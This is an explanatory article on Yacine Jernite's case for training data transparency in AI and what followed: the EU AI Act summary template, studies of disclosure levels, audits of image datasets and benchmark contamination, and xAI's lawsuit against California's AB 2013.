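# Training data transparency as a baseline for AI accountability: Yacine Jernite's argument and what came of it

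## What did Jernite argue in 2023?

Training data is the text, images, audio, video and other material from which a machine learning model learns. During training, a program shows the model a very large number of examples and keeps adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Much of the material for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, comes from the web. According to a briefing for the Virginia General Assembly, some comes from public collections like Common Crawl, a repository of scraped internet data, and companies also curate their own datasets. Disclosure varies widely among developers, from a few who publish the whole dataset to others who publish nothing.

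In December 2023 Yacine Jernite, who leads work on machine learning and society at the AI company Hugging Face, published a policy memo, *Training Data Transparency in AI*, on the company's blog. The European Union was still negotiating the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, which came into force in August 2024. The draft already contained a copyright disclosure requirement, but Jernite thought the transparency requirements in the draft and other recent proposals were too narrow.

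Hugging Face has a stake in the outcome. It runs the main platform on which developers share open models and datasets, and its job advertisement on TRYremote claims over 20 million users and 4 million models. It had also sent the EU comments on the proposed AI Act in July 2023, according to its list of policy submissions. A duty to disclose is a small burden for a company whose own models use public, documented datasets, and a larger one for its closed competitors. The platform might still face some burden, though. Kapitsaki (2026), in *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain*, points to regulatory problems that could arise when datasets on Hugging Face do not disclose their sources or how their makers cleaned them. The company's interest is a reason to check Jernite's claims about costs carefully, though not to dismiss the argument.

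### The argument

It runs in four steps:

1. A model is "first and foremost a representation of" its training data, so governing the model requires knowing what is in the data.
2. People already have legal rights over how others use their data and works, and rights against discrimination. They cannot exercise these rights without some knowledge of what a developer collected and how.
3. Developers have private reasons to withhold that knowledge.
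4. The law therefore has to set a minimum, which Jernite calls "minimum meaningful transparency".

Jernite grants that secrecy about training data may make sense for a developer. The developer may see the composition of its data as a competitive advantage, fear lawsuits over uses of uncertain legality (a motive that *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* also calls commonly cited), or treat documentation as a low priority. But other people bear the consequences, and Jernite expects the resulting "accountability gap" to widen as more developers copy the secretive ones.

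Journalists had already encountered this gap. When the *Washington Post* wanted to show readers what goes into a chatbot, it analyzed C4, a web dataset that Google had made public, because nobody outside OpenAI could examine the data behind ChatGPT. Jernite describes such work as a necessary but insufficient approximation. It also exposes developers who disclose their data to scrutiny that more secretive developers avoid.

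The claim in step 1, that data shapes the model, matters less than its position suggests. It matters mainly in the cases of discrimination and misleading test scores. Privacy and copyright claims don't depend on it, because they concern what the developer did with the material. If a developer ignores a photographer's refusal and copies the pictures anyway, the photographer has a complaint whether or not the pictures left any trace in the finished model.

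### Four things that people cannot do without disclosure

Jernite defends step 2 with four examples, three of them from EU law.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data corrected or removed. Editing one person's details out of a trained model was an open research problem in 2023, since the model does not store them in any one place and produces them only in some contexts. Jernite proposes that the developer instead delete the details from the current dataset and later versions of it, so that future models will not learn them from that data. But people can ask for this only once they know what the developer gathered about them, and a general description of sources will not tell them. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), they need membership access, which lets them check whether a given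 item is in the data.

The copyright example concerns the EU's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, which lets developers mine text and data from publicly accessible media, including copyrighted works, if they respect opt-outs that rights holders have expressed in a machine-readable format. In the memo, Jernite argues that as long as creators cannot see whether anyone honors an opt-out, they have little reason to invest in the tools and formats that would make opting out work, so the arrangement fails even if every developer complies.

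On discrimination, Jernite starts with automated decision systems that treat some groups worse than others, in breach of equal treatment laws. The AI Liability Directive, then a proposal, would have made it easier to hold a developer or deployer liable for failing in a duty of care. Judging whether a developer took care means examining its choices, starting with the data it selected long before deployment. The training data provides evidence of the developer's conduct that tests of the finished system cannot fully provide.

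Jernite's last example is about benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions whose results developers use to advertise their models. If the questions, or material very close to them, were in the training data, the score overstates what the model can do, just as a student's mark would if the student had seen the exam beforehand. Researchers call this data contamination, and Jernite cites studies that had found it in developers' published numbers. Jernite adds that the overlap "needs to be examined for every new evaluation". A document written when the model is released cannot cover a benchmark written a year later, so someone has to be able to go back to the data.

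### A range of tools

Much of the memo is a catalog of ways to disclose, meant to show that developers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

Some of the options give outsiders the data itself, or the means to rebuild it. Google originally released C4 as a script that anyone could run to get a close match to the original dataset, so Google did not have to redistribute the text. But many of the people with an interest in the data lack the computing power to run it. Hosting a finished copy removes that barrier but needs more governance. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, hosted The Pile this way, and a large share of the research on language models came to rely on it. Many datasets fall in between. LAION, which Stability AI and others used for the image generator Stable Diffusion, consists of text and the web addresses of images, and users download the images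 themselves.

Access can also come with conditions. Researchers can get the full ROOTS corpus, the training data of the open language model BLOOM, on request and according to their research needs. The Stack, a collection of source code, is available to anyone who agrees to keep their copy up to date, so that when programmers opt out, their code is removed from every user's copy.

Other options describe the data without releasing it. A datasheet is a structured document that states where a dataset came from, what it contains, which people it represents, why its makers built it and how they processed it. DeepMind published datasheets for its Gopher and Chinchilla models, and Google published one for the first PaLM. Jernite acknowledges that a single document can convey only so much about a corpus of millions to trillions of items. EleutherAI addressed this by writing a separate datasheet for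 each major component of The Pile.

Interactive tools go some way to closing that gap in scale, because they let outsiders put their own questions to the data. Hugging Face's Data Measurements Tool, for instance, reports a statistic called normalized pointwise mutual information. For two words *x* and *y* it is

nPMI(*x*, *y*) = log[ p(*x*, *y*) / (p(*x*) p(*y*)) ] / −log p(*x*, *y*),

where p(*x*, *y*) is the probability of finding both words together and p(*x*) and p(*y*) are the probabilities of finding each. The value is 0 if the words co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts and approaches 1 if they only ever appear together. A user can enter "woman" and "man" as anchors and see which occupations or adjectives lean toward one or the other. No table that the developer prepared in advance could anticipate every such query.

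A search index is simpler. The ROOTS search tool takes a phrase and returns matching snippets from the corpus, with potentially sensitive information blacked out. Membership tests are narrower still. The one for The Stack lets a programmer paste in code that a model has written and see which parts of it occur in the training data. A rights holder would want this kind of tool, and Jernite notes that developers can also use metadata to let people check whether their own work is in a dataset.

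### From C4 to a single sentence

The largest developers used the tools less even as the tools improved. Jernite traces this most fully for Google and DeepMind. In 2019 outsiders could reproduce C4, the data behind Google's T5 models. For Gopher in 2021 and PaLM in 2022, the companies published datasheets and some high-level documentation, but not the data. The 2023 announcement of PaLM 2 contained one sentence about training data.

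OpenAI followed a similar course with GPT and its image generator Dall-E. By GPT-4 and Dall-E 3, it was withholding all information about pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from most of its data. Anthropic, a newer company, had never published anything about the training data of its Claude models. Meta's case offers the strongest hint about why companies disclosed less. It had named its sources for the first Llama model, including a collection of books called books3. After books3 came up in a copyright lawsuit, Meta cut its account of the data for Llama 2 to one paragraph, plus a page of safety and bias analysis. This fits the view that disclosure invites lawsuits, which then discourage further disclosure, but the order of events alone does not prove that this was Meta's reason.

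Smaller organizations were more open. EleutherAI and the BigScience and BigCode projects (the groups behind BLOOM and The Stack) used the full range of tools, and MosaicML, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Hugging Face itself built models on public, documented datasets. So Jernite could reasonably say that openness was technically feasible. These examples do not show whether it was commercially feasible for a company at the frontier.

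Jernite listed prominent cases rather than counting models, but later counts are mostly consistent with his record. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which Jernite co-wrote, covers five years of downloads from Hugging Face. Models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Some of that fall probably reflects a shift from small text-classification and embedding models, which dominated the early years, to far larger generative ones. The figures cover only models that anyone can download, so they leave out the closed products that Jernite criticized most.

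*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the better source for the big companies. It scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the areas where companies were most opaque. The two averages are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition added new indicators and companies. The decline has also not been steady, since the 2024 edition reported an improvement. Maynard found that Google, Meta and OpenAI have since published training data summaries under the AI Act, so the law has countered the decline to some extent.

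### What the memo asks for

Despite its subtitle, the memo has no numbered list of recommendations. Its requests come in the opening summary and the closing paragraphs, and they amount to this:

- **A public minimum.** The law should set standards of transparency that apply "any time a developer uses data involving external rights holders". They should be detailed enough to give researchers and civil society sufficient access to the relevant aspects of a training dataset.
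- **Support for open datasets.** Governments should help developers build and share large training datasets for research and development. The support that Jernite describes is legal clarity, not money.
- **Guidance on opt-outs.** In particular, the EU should explain in operational terms how its text and data mining rules apply to machine learning.

Jernite writes that full release "may not always be feasible or desirable", and does not ask developers to release every dataset. The requests for a disclosure duty and clearer rules complement each other, because open developers take a legal risk that secretive ones avoid. A disclosure duty would extend that risk to all developers, and clearer rules would reduce it.

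The memo does not define the minimum. Jernite reviews the tools to "help determine" what a minimum might be in various settings but never says which of them a developer would have to use, so even a legislator who agreed with the whole memo would not know what to write into the law.

### From a principle to a form

Jernite supplied a definition two months later. On February 22, 2024 the National AI Advisory Committee, a body that advises the US president, heard four speakers on what minimum standards of data transparency should apply to model creators. Jernite posted the opening statement as *Policy Questions Blog 1* on Hugging Face. It separates best practice from a universal minimum. Datasheets, measurements, interactive tools and direct access are best practice: Jernite would encourage them everywhere and require them for sensitive uses, but thought them too dependent on context to impose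 on everyone, including loose collaborations of volunteers. The universal minimum consists of two lists:

- the datasets that went into the system, with the size and purpose of each, from pre-training through fine-tuning to evaluation;
- the sources of the material in those datasets, such as web scraping, licensing deals, the company's own users or paid data workers, and the conditions under which the developer obtained it.

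Ideally a developer would break down its data sources by training stage, so that a reader could see, for example, that the fine-tuning data came mostly from users' conversations and the pre-training data mostly from a web crawl. An investigator could then check the most common websites for bias, check the licensing deals for signs of market concentration, or examine the terms of service under which a company took its users' data.

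This is much less than the four examples of 2023 require. A forum member who knows that a developer scraped the forum still can't tell whether their own posts are in the dataset, and a list of sources does not show whether the dataset includes a benchmark's questions. Jernite concedes that the minimum is necessary for other safeguards to work but not sufficient. The statement also adds an argument that was only implicit in the memo. Jernite told the committee that regulators cannot skip the data and examine only the model, because tests of finished models are still too immature to be the sole basis for regulation and may never capture everything that matters to society.

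The committee, whose members included a senior vice president of Google and a co-founder of Anthropic, did not adopt a minimum. Its proceedings, *Towards Standards for Data Transparency for AI Models* (2024), record agreement that knowing what kind of data a model was trained on is important for deploying it responsibly. They also note that there was no shared definition of data transparency and that disclosure can conflict with privacy and trade secrets.

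The idea got further in Europe. The final AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" public summary of training content. In June 2024, Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), of the think tank Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation, proposed a format for it and thanked Jernite for advice. Jernite endorsed the proposal in *EU Training Data Transparency*, on Hugging Face's blog, and argued in particular for listing the web domains that contribute most to a dataset. FineWeb, an open dataset from 2024, draws on about 4 million domains. The top 1,000 account for 13% of its pages and the top 10,000 for 28%. A short list can therefore describe a surprisingly large part of a crawl with little effort from the developer, but even a list of 10,000 domains would leave out 72% of the pages and nearly all of the smaller sites.

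The European Commission published its official template in July 2025, and Jernite, posting as yjernite, tried it out on SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face. Reading the guidelines and completing the form took two hours. Jernite called the template "a step forward" but said its impact would depend on what companies that otherwise disclose nothing revealed in it. SmolLM3 was about the easiest case possible, because Hugging Face could answer "no" to the questions about licensing deals, private datasets, its own web crawling and user data, and link to public datasets for most of the rest. Two hours is good evidence that the form does not burden open developers, but it is a poor guide to the work facing a company with licensing contracts, its own crawlers and a billion users.

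## What can each kind of disclosure let an outsider check?

Jernite's four examples call for different amounts of disclosure, but the memo does not specify how much each one needs. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, by Judy Hanwen Shen and nine colleagues at Stanford University, sorts disclosure into levels and assigns each purpose the lowest level that would serve it.

Documentation is the lower level of disclosure, and it comes in two kinds. Dataset information covers the data's size and sources, whether it includes personal or copyrighted material, and how the developer cleaned it. Supply chain information covers how the data reached the developer, including who collected it, under what license or consent, and what the people who labeled it earned. The higher level is access to the data itself. Membership access only lets an outsider check whether a given item is in the data,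 partial access provides samples or portions, and full access provides all of it.

| What an outsider wants to do | Least disclosure needed, according to Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Learn whether the data includes personal information at all | Dataset and supply chain information |
| Learn whether their own name or likeness is in it | Membership access |
| Check whether a particular copyrighted work is in it | Membership access |
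| Check whether the developer had licenses | Supply chain information |
| Judge whether the data represents a population | A large random sample, or full access |
| Get assurance that test questions are not in the data | Dataset information (how the developer processed the data) |
| Check whether particular test questions are in it | Membership access |
| Learn how data workers were treated | Supply chain information |

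Shen and colleagues use "specification gap" to mean the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and the disclosure it requires. Laws meant to protect people's personal data require only descriptions, and no current policy mandates the membership access that individuals need. Similarly, the EU AI Act requires "sufficiently representative" data for high-risk systems, such as those in health care and criminal justice, but an auditor would need a large sample or the whole dataset to judge how representative the data is.

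The table also holds only if developers tell the truth. Checking a disclosure usually takes more access than the disclosure provides. For example, a regulator could test a list of sources with membership queries, but would need the training data to check the answers.

### A novelist looks for her book

Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her latest book.

She starts with a general description, such as OpenAI's statement under California's disclosure law. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), the statement lists publicly available internet sources, licensed third-party datasets, synthetic data, and data from human labelers and users. Her novel might be in the internet sources, the licensed datasets, or neither. Learning that the data includes copyrighted works would not help her, because copyright covers a work from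 its creation and so applies to most recent writing. She also can't check the description by questioning the model, which may have learned from her book without ever reproducing a passage.

Supply chain information is more useful when it names specific deals or datasets. If the developer names a deal with her publisher, she can ask the publisher which titles it covered. If the developer names a public dataset, she can search it, which gives her the equivalent of membership access. Meta made this kind of disclosure when it mentioned books3.

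A list of web domains shows her which sites the crawler visited. If a site known for pirated books is on it, she has good reason to be suspicious, though the crawler may have taken only some of the site's files. If her publisher's site is on it, the developer may have only the sample chapter posted there. If neither is listed, she learns very little, because lists of the largest domains leave out most of the web, as the FineWeb figures showed, and a developer can get books without crawling the web.

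A membership query gives her a direct answer, but the answer depends on what counts as a match. Shen and colleagues call membership "an inherently fuzzy concept". A search for one sentence may find only a review that quotes it, and a search for the exact text may miss a scan full of typos, a paraphrase or a translation. She would learn more from a tool that reported how much of the book it had found and where, but she would still have to trust the developer that the result was accurate.

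Partial access hardly helps her. If the dataset contains one copy of her novel and the developer releases a random 0.1% of the items, the sample has a one in a thousand chance of including it.

With full access, the novelist or an expert she hires can look for every edition and excerpt, count the copies and see where they came from. She still can't be sure that the developer handed over everything. Outsiders generally struggle to detect omissions because they don't know what to test for, but she can at least test the model for signs of her book. Even a complete dataset would not settle whether the use was lawful. In the United States, that depends largely on fair use, which is still in dispute.

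With full access, an outsider can also start from a model's output and look for matching text in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI publishes. Its index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so a program can find a phrase without reading the whole corpus. The tool finds the longest passages in a model's response that occur word for word in the data, keeps the long and unusual ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. For one OLMo model, it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). In a test on 98 conversations, the process took about 4.5 seconds per response.

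In one example, the model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the line "I'm going on an adventure" matched a piece of hobbit fan fiction. A match proves that the phrase was in the data, but Liu and colleagues warn that it does not prove that the document caused the output. The method also depends on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with changed names. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it fell 30 to 45 points behind another method at ranking the true source, because every new name interrupts the match. It would probably miss a reworded copy of the novelist's prose for the same reason.

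### Personal data

CommonPool, an image dataset hosted by Hugging Face, shows how much an audit can add to honest documentation. It contains the web addresses and captions of 12.8 billion images. Its makers wrote in the datasheet, part of *DataComp* (2023), that the dataset was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data. They supplied software to blur faces and warned that the face detector could fail.

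Two years later, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined the data itself. They downloaded a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million items, extracted the text from the images, and ran software that flags personal information. Many of the flags were false, so they checked them by hand and found credit cards, passports, driver's licenses, social security numbers and birth certificates.

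The researchers were strict about which résumés they counted. A keyword search returned 3,770 candidates, of which 805 were legible résumés or cover letters that were not obviously fake. The researchers counted only the 168 they could link to a real person through an online profile or news story that shared at least three details with the document. From these they estimate that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such images. They also estimate that the blurring misses at least 100 million faces. The true numbers are probably higher, because the text search covered mainly English and the software overlooks some personal information.

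Readers could learn from the datasheet that there was a problem, and from the audit how large it was and how often the safeguard failed. Neither shows whether a particular person's passport is in the dataset, so that person would need to search the dataset itself.

They would also need to know which models were trained on it. People had downloaded the DataComp datasets more than two million times, but Hong and colleagues could not tell whether any popular commercial model had been trained on CommonPool, because companies often do not disclose their training data. If a developer just named the dataset, anyone could apply the audit's findings to its model.

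But finding the data does not guarantee a remedy. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier image dataset, and wanted them removed, one of its makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

### Bias, and a directive that never became law

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured how much of a model's gender bias an outsider can predict from its training data. They used classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of almost 200 million people in LAION-400M, an open dataset of 400 million captioned images. In images whose captions contained words about crime, the share of people labeled Middle Eastern was about three times their share of the whole dataset. The share labeled Black was 51% higher than in the whole dataset, and the share labeled White was 22% lower.

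They then took more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each one they found the images with that word in the caption that showed only women or only men, and calculated the proportion showing women. This was their measure of bias in the data. To measure bias in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, they computed for each category *c*

d(*c*) = [ mean of cos(*x*, *c*) over images *x* of women − mean of cos(*y*, *c*) over images *y* of men ] / standard deviation of cos(*w*, *c*) over all the images *w*,

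where cos is the similarity that the model assigns to an image and a word. A positive value means that the model associates the category more with women. For Stable Diffusion, they had the model draw each category up to 500 times, aiming for 100 usable pictures, and counted the women.

In a linear fit, bias in the data accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias, depending on the test images, and about 64% for Stable Diffusion. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not retrain a model on altered data. The Stable Diffusion versions were trained on subsets of the larger LAION-5B, which the researchers expected to be similar to the data they analyzed. Their results on race were inconclusive because too few of the categories appeared with people who were not White.

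Simple counts therefore leave roughly a third of the gender bias unexplained. That third may come from less direct patterns in the data or from training itself. This fits an objection by Shen and colleagues, who write that a representative dataset is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for an unbiased model. Developers can compensate for a skewed dataset by giving more weight to examples from underrepresented groups during training, and a model trained on balanced data can still be biased. Anyone who wants to know whether a model is biased should test it. Girrbach and colleagues tested CLIP and Stable Diffusion, and they did not need the training data for that half of their study.

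Jernite's example still holds despite the objection, because the example concerns the developer's duty of care. If tests show that a hiring tool favors men, the training data can still help show whether the developer should have foreseen this.

The law that Jernite had in mind was never passed, though. The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, it would have let national courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage. It would also have created a presumption, which the defendant could rebut, that the system caused the damage. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) recounts that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The Commission formally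 withdrew it that October.

A revival looks uncertain. In a debate on October 22, 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended the withdrawal. The example still has a legal basis in equal treatment laws, but a weaker one than in 2023. Victims have also lost a proposed way of getting evidence through the courts, which makes public disclosure more important to them.

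### Contaminated test scores

The minimum in the table looks too low for benchmarks. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a later model in the open series that OLMoTrace serves, for exact and semantic duplicates of test questions. A semantic duplicate is worded differently but poses the same task or a broader one, so learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question.

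The search covered all the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. The researchers converted the text into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and found the closest matches for each test question. A language model then judged which matches were real duplicates. The researchers checked 190 of these judgments by hand and found that the model had wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates but missed up to 30% of one type of duplicate, so the totals are more likely too low than too high.

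They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, which come from programming competitions. Duplicates are to be expected for exercises as basic as MBPP's. One asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain something like that. But at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, were in the training data word for word, which is harder to excuse. Olmo's developers had filtered the data with standard methods and had reported a ZebraLogic score. They have since fixed the error.

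To see how much duplicates matter, the researchers trained models on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half. On MuSR, which tests multistep reasoning, scores on the unseen half rose by 10 to 11 points when duplicates made up 4 in every 10,000 training items, their estimate of the natural rate. But these duplicates were synthetic, and the researchers had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data, so the experiment does not show that any published score was inflated by that amount.

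Shen and colleagues list a description of data processing as the least disclosure that could assure outsiders that there is no overlap. For Olmo 3, such a description would have been truthful but falsely reassuring. Membership access would have let anyone find the copied ZebraLogic puzzles by pasting them in. If it relied on matching text, it would have missed most of the semantic duplicates. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried the filters that developers and other researchers use, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had confirmed. Finding the rest took the data itself and about two days of computing on eight high-end GPUs.

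### What the contents leave out

Orr, whose article supplied the OpenAI example, doubts that even much more detailed disclosure would produce accountability. Orr argues that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why it is there or how anyone could contest it. The argument draws on *The social construction of datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024), a study based on interviews with dataset creators. The creators improvise and revise as they go, but the documentation written afterward presents their work as a tidy sequence of steps. Orr also uses web crawlers as an example. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own, and outsiders do not know how the crawlers choose pages. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favor older, well-linked, English-language sites.

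The objection is strongest for bias. Suppose two developers release equally skewed datasets, but one tried to correct the skew and the other never looked for it. The contents wouldn't reveal that difference, but a court would probably judge the two developers differently. The objection matters much less for privacy and copyright, because a person whose passport is in CommonPool has a complaint whatever the reason for collecting it.

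Outsiders can also use the contents to test the reasons developers give. CommonPool's makers meant to hide faces, and Olmo's developers meant to remove test questions. Outsiders discovered how far each effort fell short only because they had the data.

Orr shows, as do Shen and colleagues, that disclosure is not enough for accountability, which Jernite had already conceded in the statement to the National AI Advisory Committee. If Orr is right, there is a further precondition, which is that people know the reasons behind the data as well as its contents. Neither work refutes Jernite's claim that disclosure is a precondition, because that would require showing that outsiders can hold a developer to account without learning what was in the data.

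### Examining a model without its data

For some purposes, an outsider can check a model without seeing its training data. Tests of the finished model can reveal that it treats groups differently, and a regulator could act on that result.

Outsiders can sometimes recover training data from a model too. Hong and colleagues note that researchers have extracted memorized text from ChatGPT, including personal information, and have made Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen produce near copies of training images by entering the original captions. If a chatbot recites a whole chapter of the novelist's book, she has little need for a membership query. If it recites nothing, that doesn't show her book was left out of the training data, because a model can memorize a text that nobody manages to extract. Short recited passages are weak evidence that a text was included. Shen and colleagues cite experiments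 in which models completed passages word for word although the passages were not in their training data, apparently by assembling them from fragments.

Other facts leave no trace in a model, such as whether people consented to the collection of their data or what the developer paid its data workers. To learn these, outsiders depend on what the developer discloses or on complaints from people who were involved.

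Some outsiders can get access to training data through the courts, without any public disclosure. A US district court has allowed data owners to inspect developers' training data for unauthorized use. This weakens the case for making everything public, but those owners were already in court. Before going to court, the novelist would need some reason to think her book was in the data, and a public list of sources might give her one.

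## Why do developers object, and how good are their reasons?

Many developers don't want to disclose the list of sources that would help the novelist. Some of their reasons, if accepted, would rule out almost any disclosure. Others are objections only to disclosing more than a general description. Most of the lobbying has been about how much detail to require.

In California, opponents got much of what they asked for. According to the appendix to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, legislators introduced AB 2013, the state's training data transparency law, in January 2024. Early critics, identified there only as "several key groups", doubted that the bill was technically feasible and said that it defined key terms vaguely and protected trade secrets too weakly. A committee then changed the required "description" of the data to "a high-level summary". Lobbyists next argued that disclosure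 could hinder competition and that the phrase "but not limited to", which precedes the list of required topics, was too vague. The Senate let developers give the amount of data in general ranges and added exemptions, including one for systems that operate aircraft. Other organizations wanted the law to cover only high-risk AI, but the Senate instead narrowed the bill to generative AI.

The EU built a compromise into the AI Act. The public summary must help rights holders while taking account of trade secrets, and it doesn't have to list every copyrighted work. In early 2025 the AI Office, which enforces these rules, proposed that developers list the top 10% of the web domains they had scraped for each type of data. Smaller companies would list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever was fewer. The law firm Slaughter and May expected developers and rights holders to keep lobbying over the template's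 structure and content.

### Trade secrets

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made the fullest case against disclosure. It sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. In January it asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against xAI while the case went on.

*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that models differ largely because their data differs. For example, many developers might train a legal model on rulings from courts' websites, but one might also find a less obvious source or assemble its own collection of briefs on common legal questions. If it had to name the extra source, its rivals could get the same material. xAI says rivals could also use its dataset sizes and cleaning methods to see where their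 own training falls short.

This worry is reasonable for an unusual source or a carefully chosen mixture, but it is a poor reason to hide that a model was trained on a web crawl or that the crawl included copyrighted works, since any competitor would assume both. The worry partly applies to Jernite's universal minimum, because a list of datasets and sources could reveal an unusual one. A law could let developers report such a source to a regulator in confidence, and xAI fairly complains that AB 2013 gives it no way to mark anything as confidential.

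xAI turns this worry into a constitutional claim under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, that trade secrets can be property. xAI reasons that the owner of a secret has, above all, the right to keep others out. Publication destroys that right, and California offers no payment. xAI calls this a *per se* taking, meaning one that requires compensation without any balancing of interests.

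As a fallback, xAI argues that the law fails the balancing test, which considers the economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. On expectations, xAI points out that it began building its models in 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill. But by its own account it released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, after the governor had signed the law. In *Monsanto*, the Court found no taking of data that the company had submitted when the law already allowed the government to disclose it. Monsanto submitted its data to get permission to sell pesticides, so the comparison is imperfect, but it weakens xAI's argument about the newer models.

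Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes him as accepting that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets", but he objected that xAI had described the industry rather than itself. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the company conceded that many developers' datasets overlap. It never alleged that its own were unique or unusual in size, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

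A company can't reasonably be expected to describe a secret in a public filing, but it can give a court such details under seal. xAI's own motion cites protective orders that courts have issued for AI training data. xAI also published a general statement about its data the day after it sued, and told the court that this statement revealed no trade secrets. Its real fear is that California will find the statement not detailed enough and demand more.

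### Compelled speech and the claim that summaries help nobody

xAI's second claim rests on the First Amendment, which protects a speaker's choice of what not to say, including facts. xAI argues that AB 2013 dictates the content of its speech, so the court should apply strict scrutiny, under which few laws survive. It also accuses the state of favoring certain viewpoints, because the law exempts security, aviation and defense systems and because supporters hoped that disclosure would expose biased data.

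Bernal agreed that courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a duty to tell the public something, but commercial speech is an exception. He found that AB 2013 probably fits the exception because it gives people information about a product they might use. The language about bias that xAI quoted came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, and he saw nothing in the statute intended to influence what models produce.

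He therefore used the intermediate test from *Central Hudson*, a Supreme Court case on commercial speech. Under that test, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is not more extensive than necessary. He considered a more lenient test for purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures, but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used it outside misleading advertising.

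xAI says that consumers care how a model performs and cannot judge that from the sources or size of its datasets, so summaries of the datasets mainly benefit competitors. It says its model cards, documents that report test results, are a better source of information. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes Bernal's reply that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. His example is someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical or scientific data before relying on the model.

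xAI is probably right that few ordinary users will read a summary. They can still benefit if researchers, journalists or business customers read it for them, and many of those people have the expertise that xAI says only its competitors have. The authors of a brief supporting California, writing in Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, give the example of companies that use AI hiring tools. Such tools already face discrimination suits, and a company cannot assess its own risk if it knows nothing about the data behind its tool.

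Performance tests also cannot replace information about data, because contamination (test material in the training data) can inflate the scores. xAI tells the court that its models have "consistently topped performance benchmarks" and offers this as proof of the value of its datasets. A high-level summary of the data would not rule out contamination, so xAI's example supports more disclosure rather than none.

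Critics who want stronger laws also find the current summaries unhelpful. Orr likens them to "transparency theater", partly because nobody can use them to compare how datasets might affect different groups. Orr is objecting to vagueness, while xAI's trade secret claim is about detail. Naming sources makes a summary more useful to the public but also to rivals, and a summary vague enough to protect every secret will usually be of little use. xAI therefore can't fully argue that the same summary is both unhelpful and too revealing.

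Bernal left the question open. He thought further evidence might show that summaries have limited value to consumers or that the law goes further than it needs to. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning its First Amendment claim, but not the likelihood that an injunction requires.

### One hundred words or one hundred pages

xAI's last claim is that the law is unconstitutionally vague. It never defines "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it cannot know whether a high-level summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages. It also asks whether the law covers only the data used in training or everything used in development, which may be a much larger set.

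The judge was not persuaded on the first point, since xAI used the word "dataset" freely throughout its own complaint. He also thought the list of topics made "high-level summary" clear enough for now. He left the difference between training and development data for later, when the court would have more evidence of how the industry uses the terms. Some of the uncertainty comes from the earlier lobbying. The legislature adopted "high-level" in response to critics who feared too much disclosure, and the phrase gives developers little idea of how much they must disclose.

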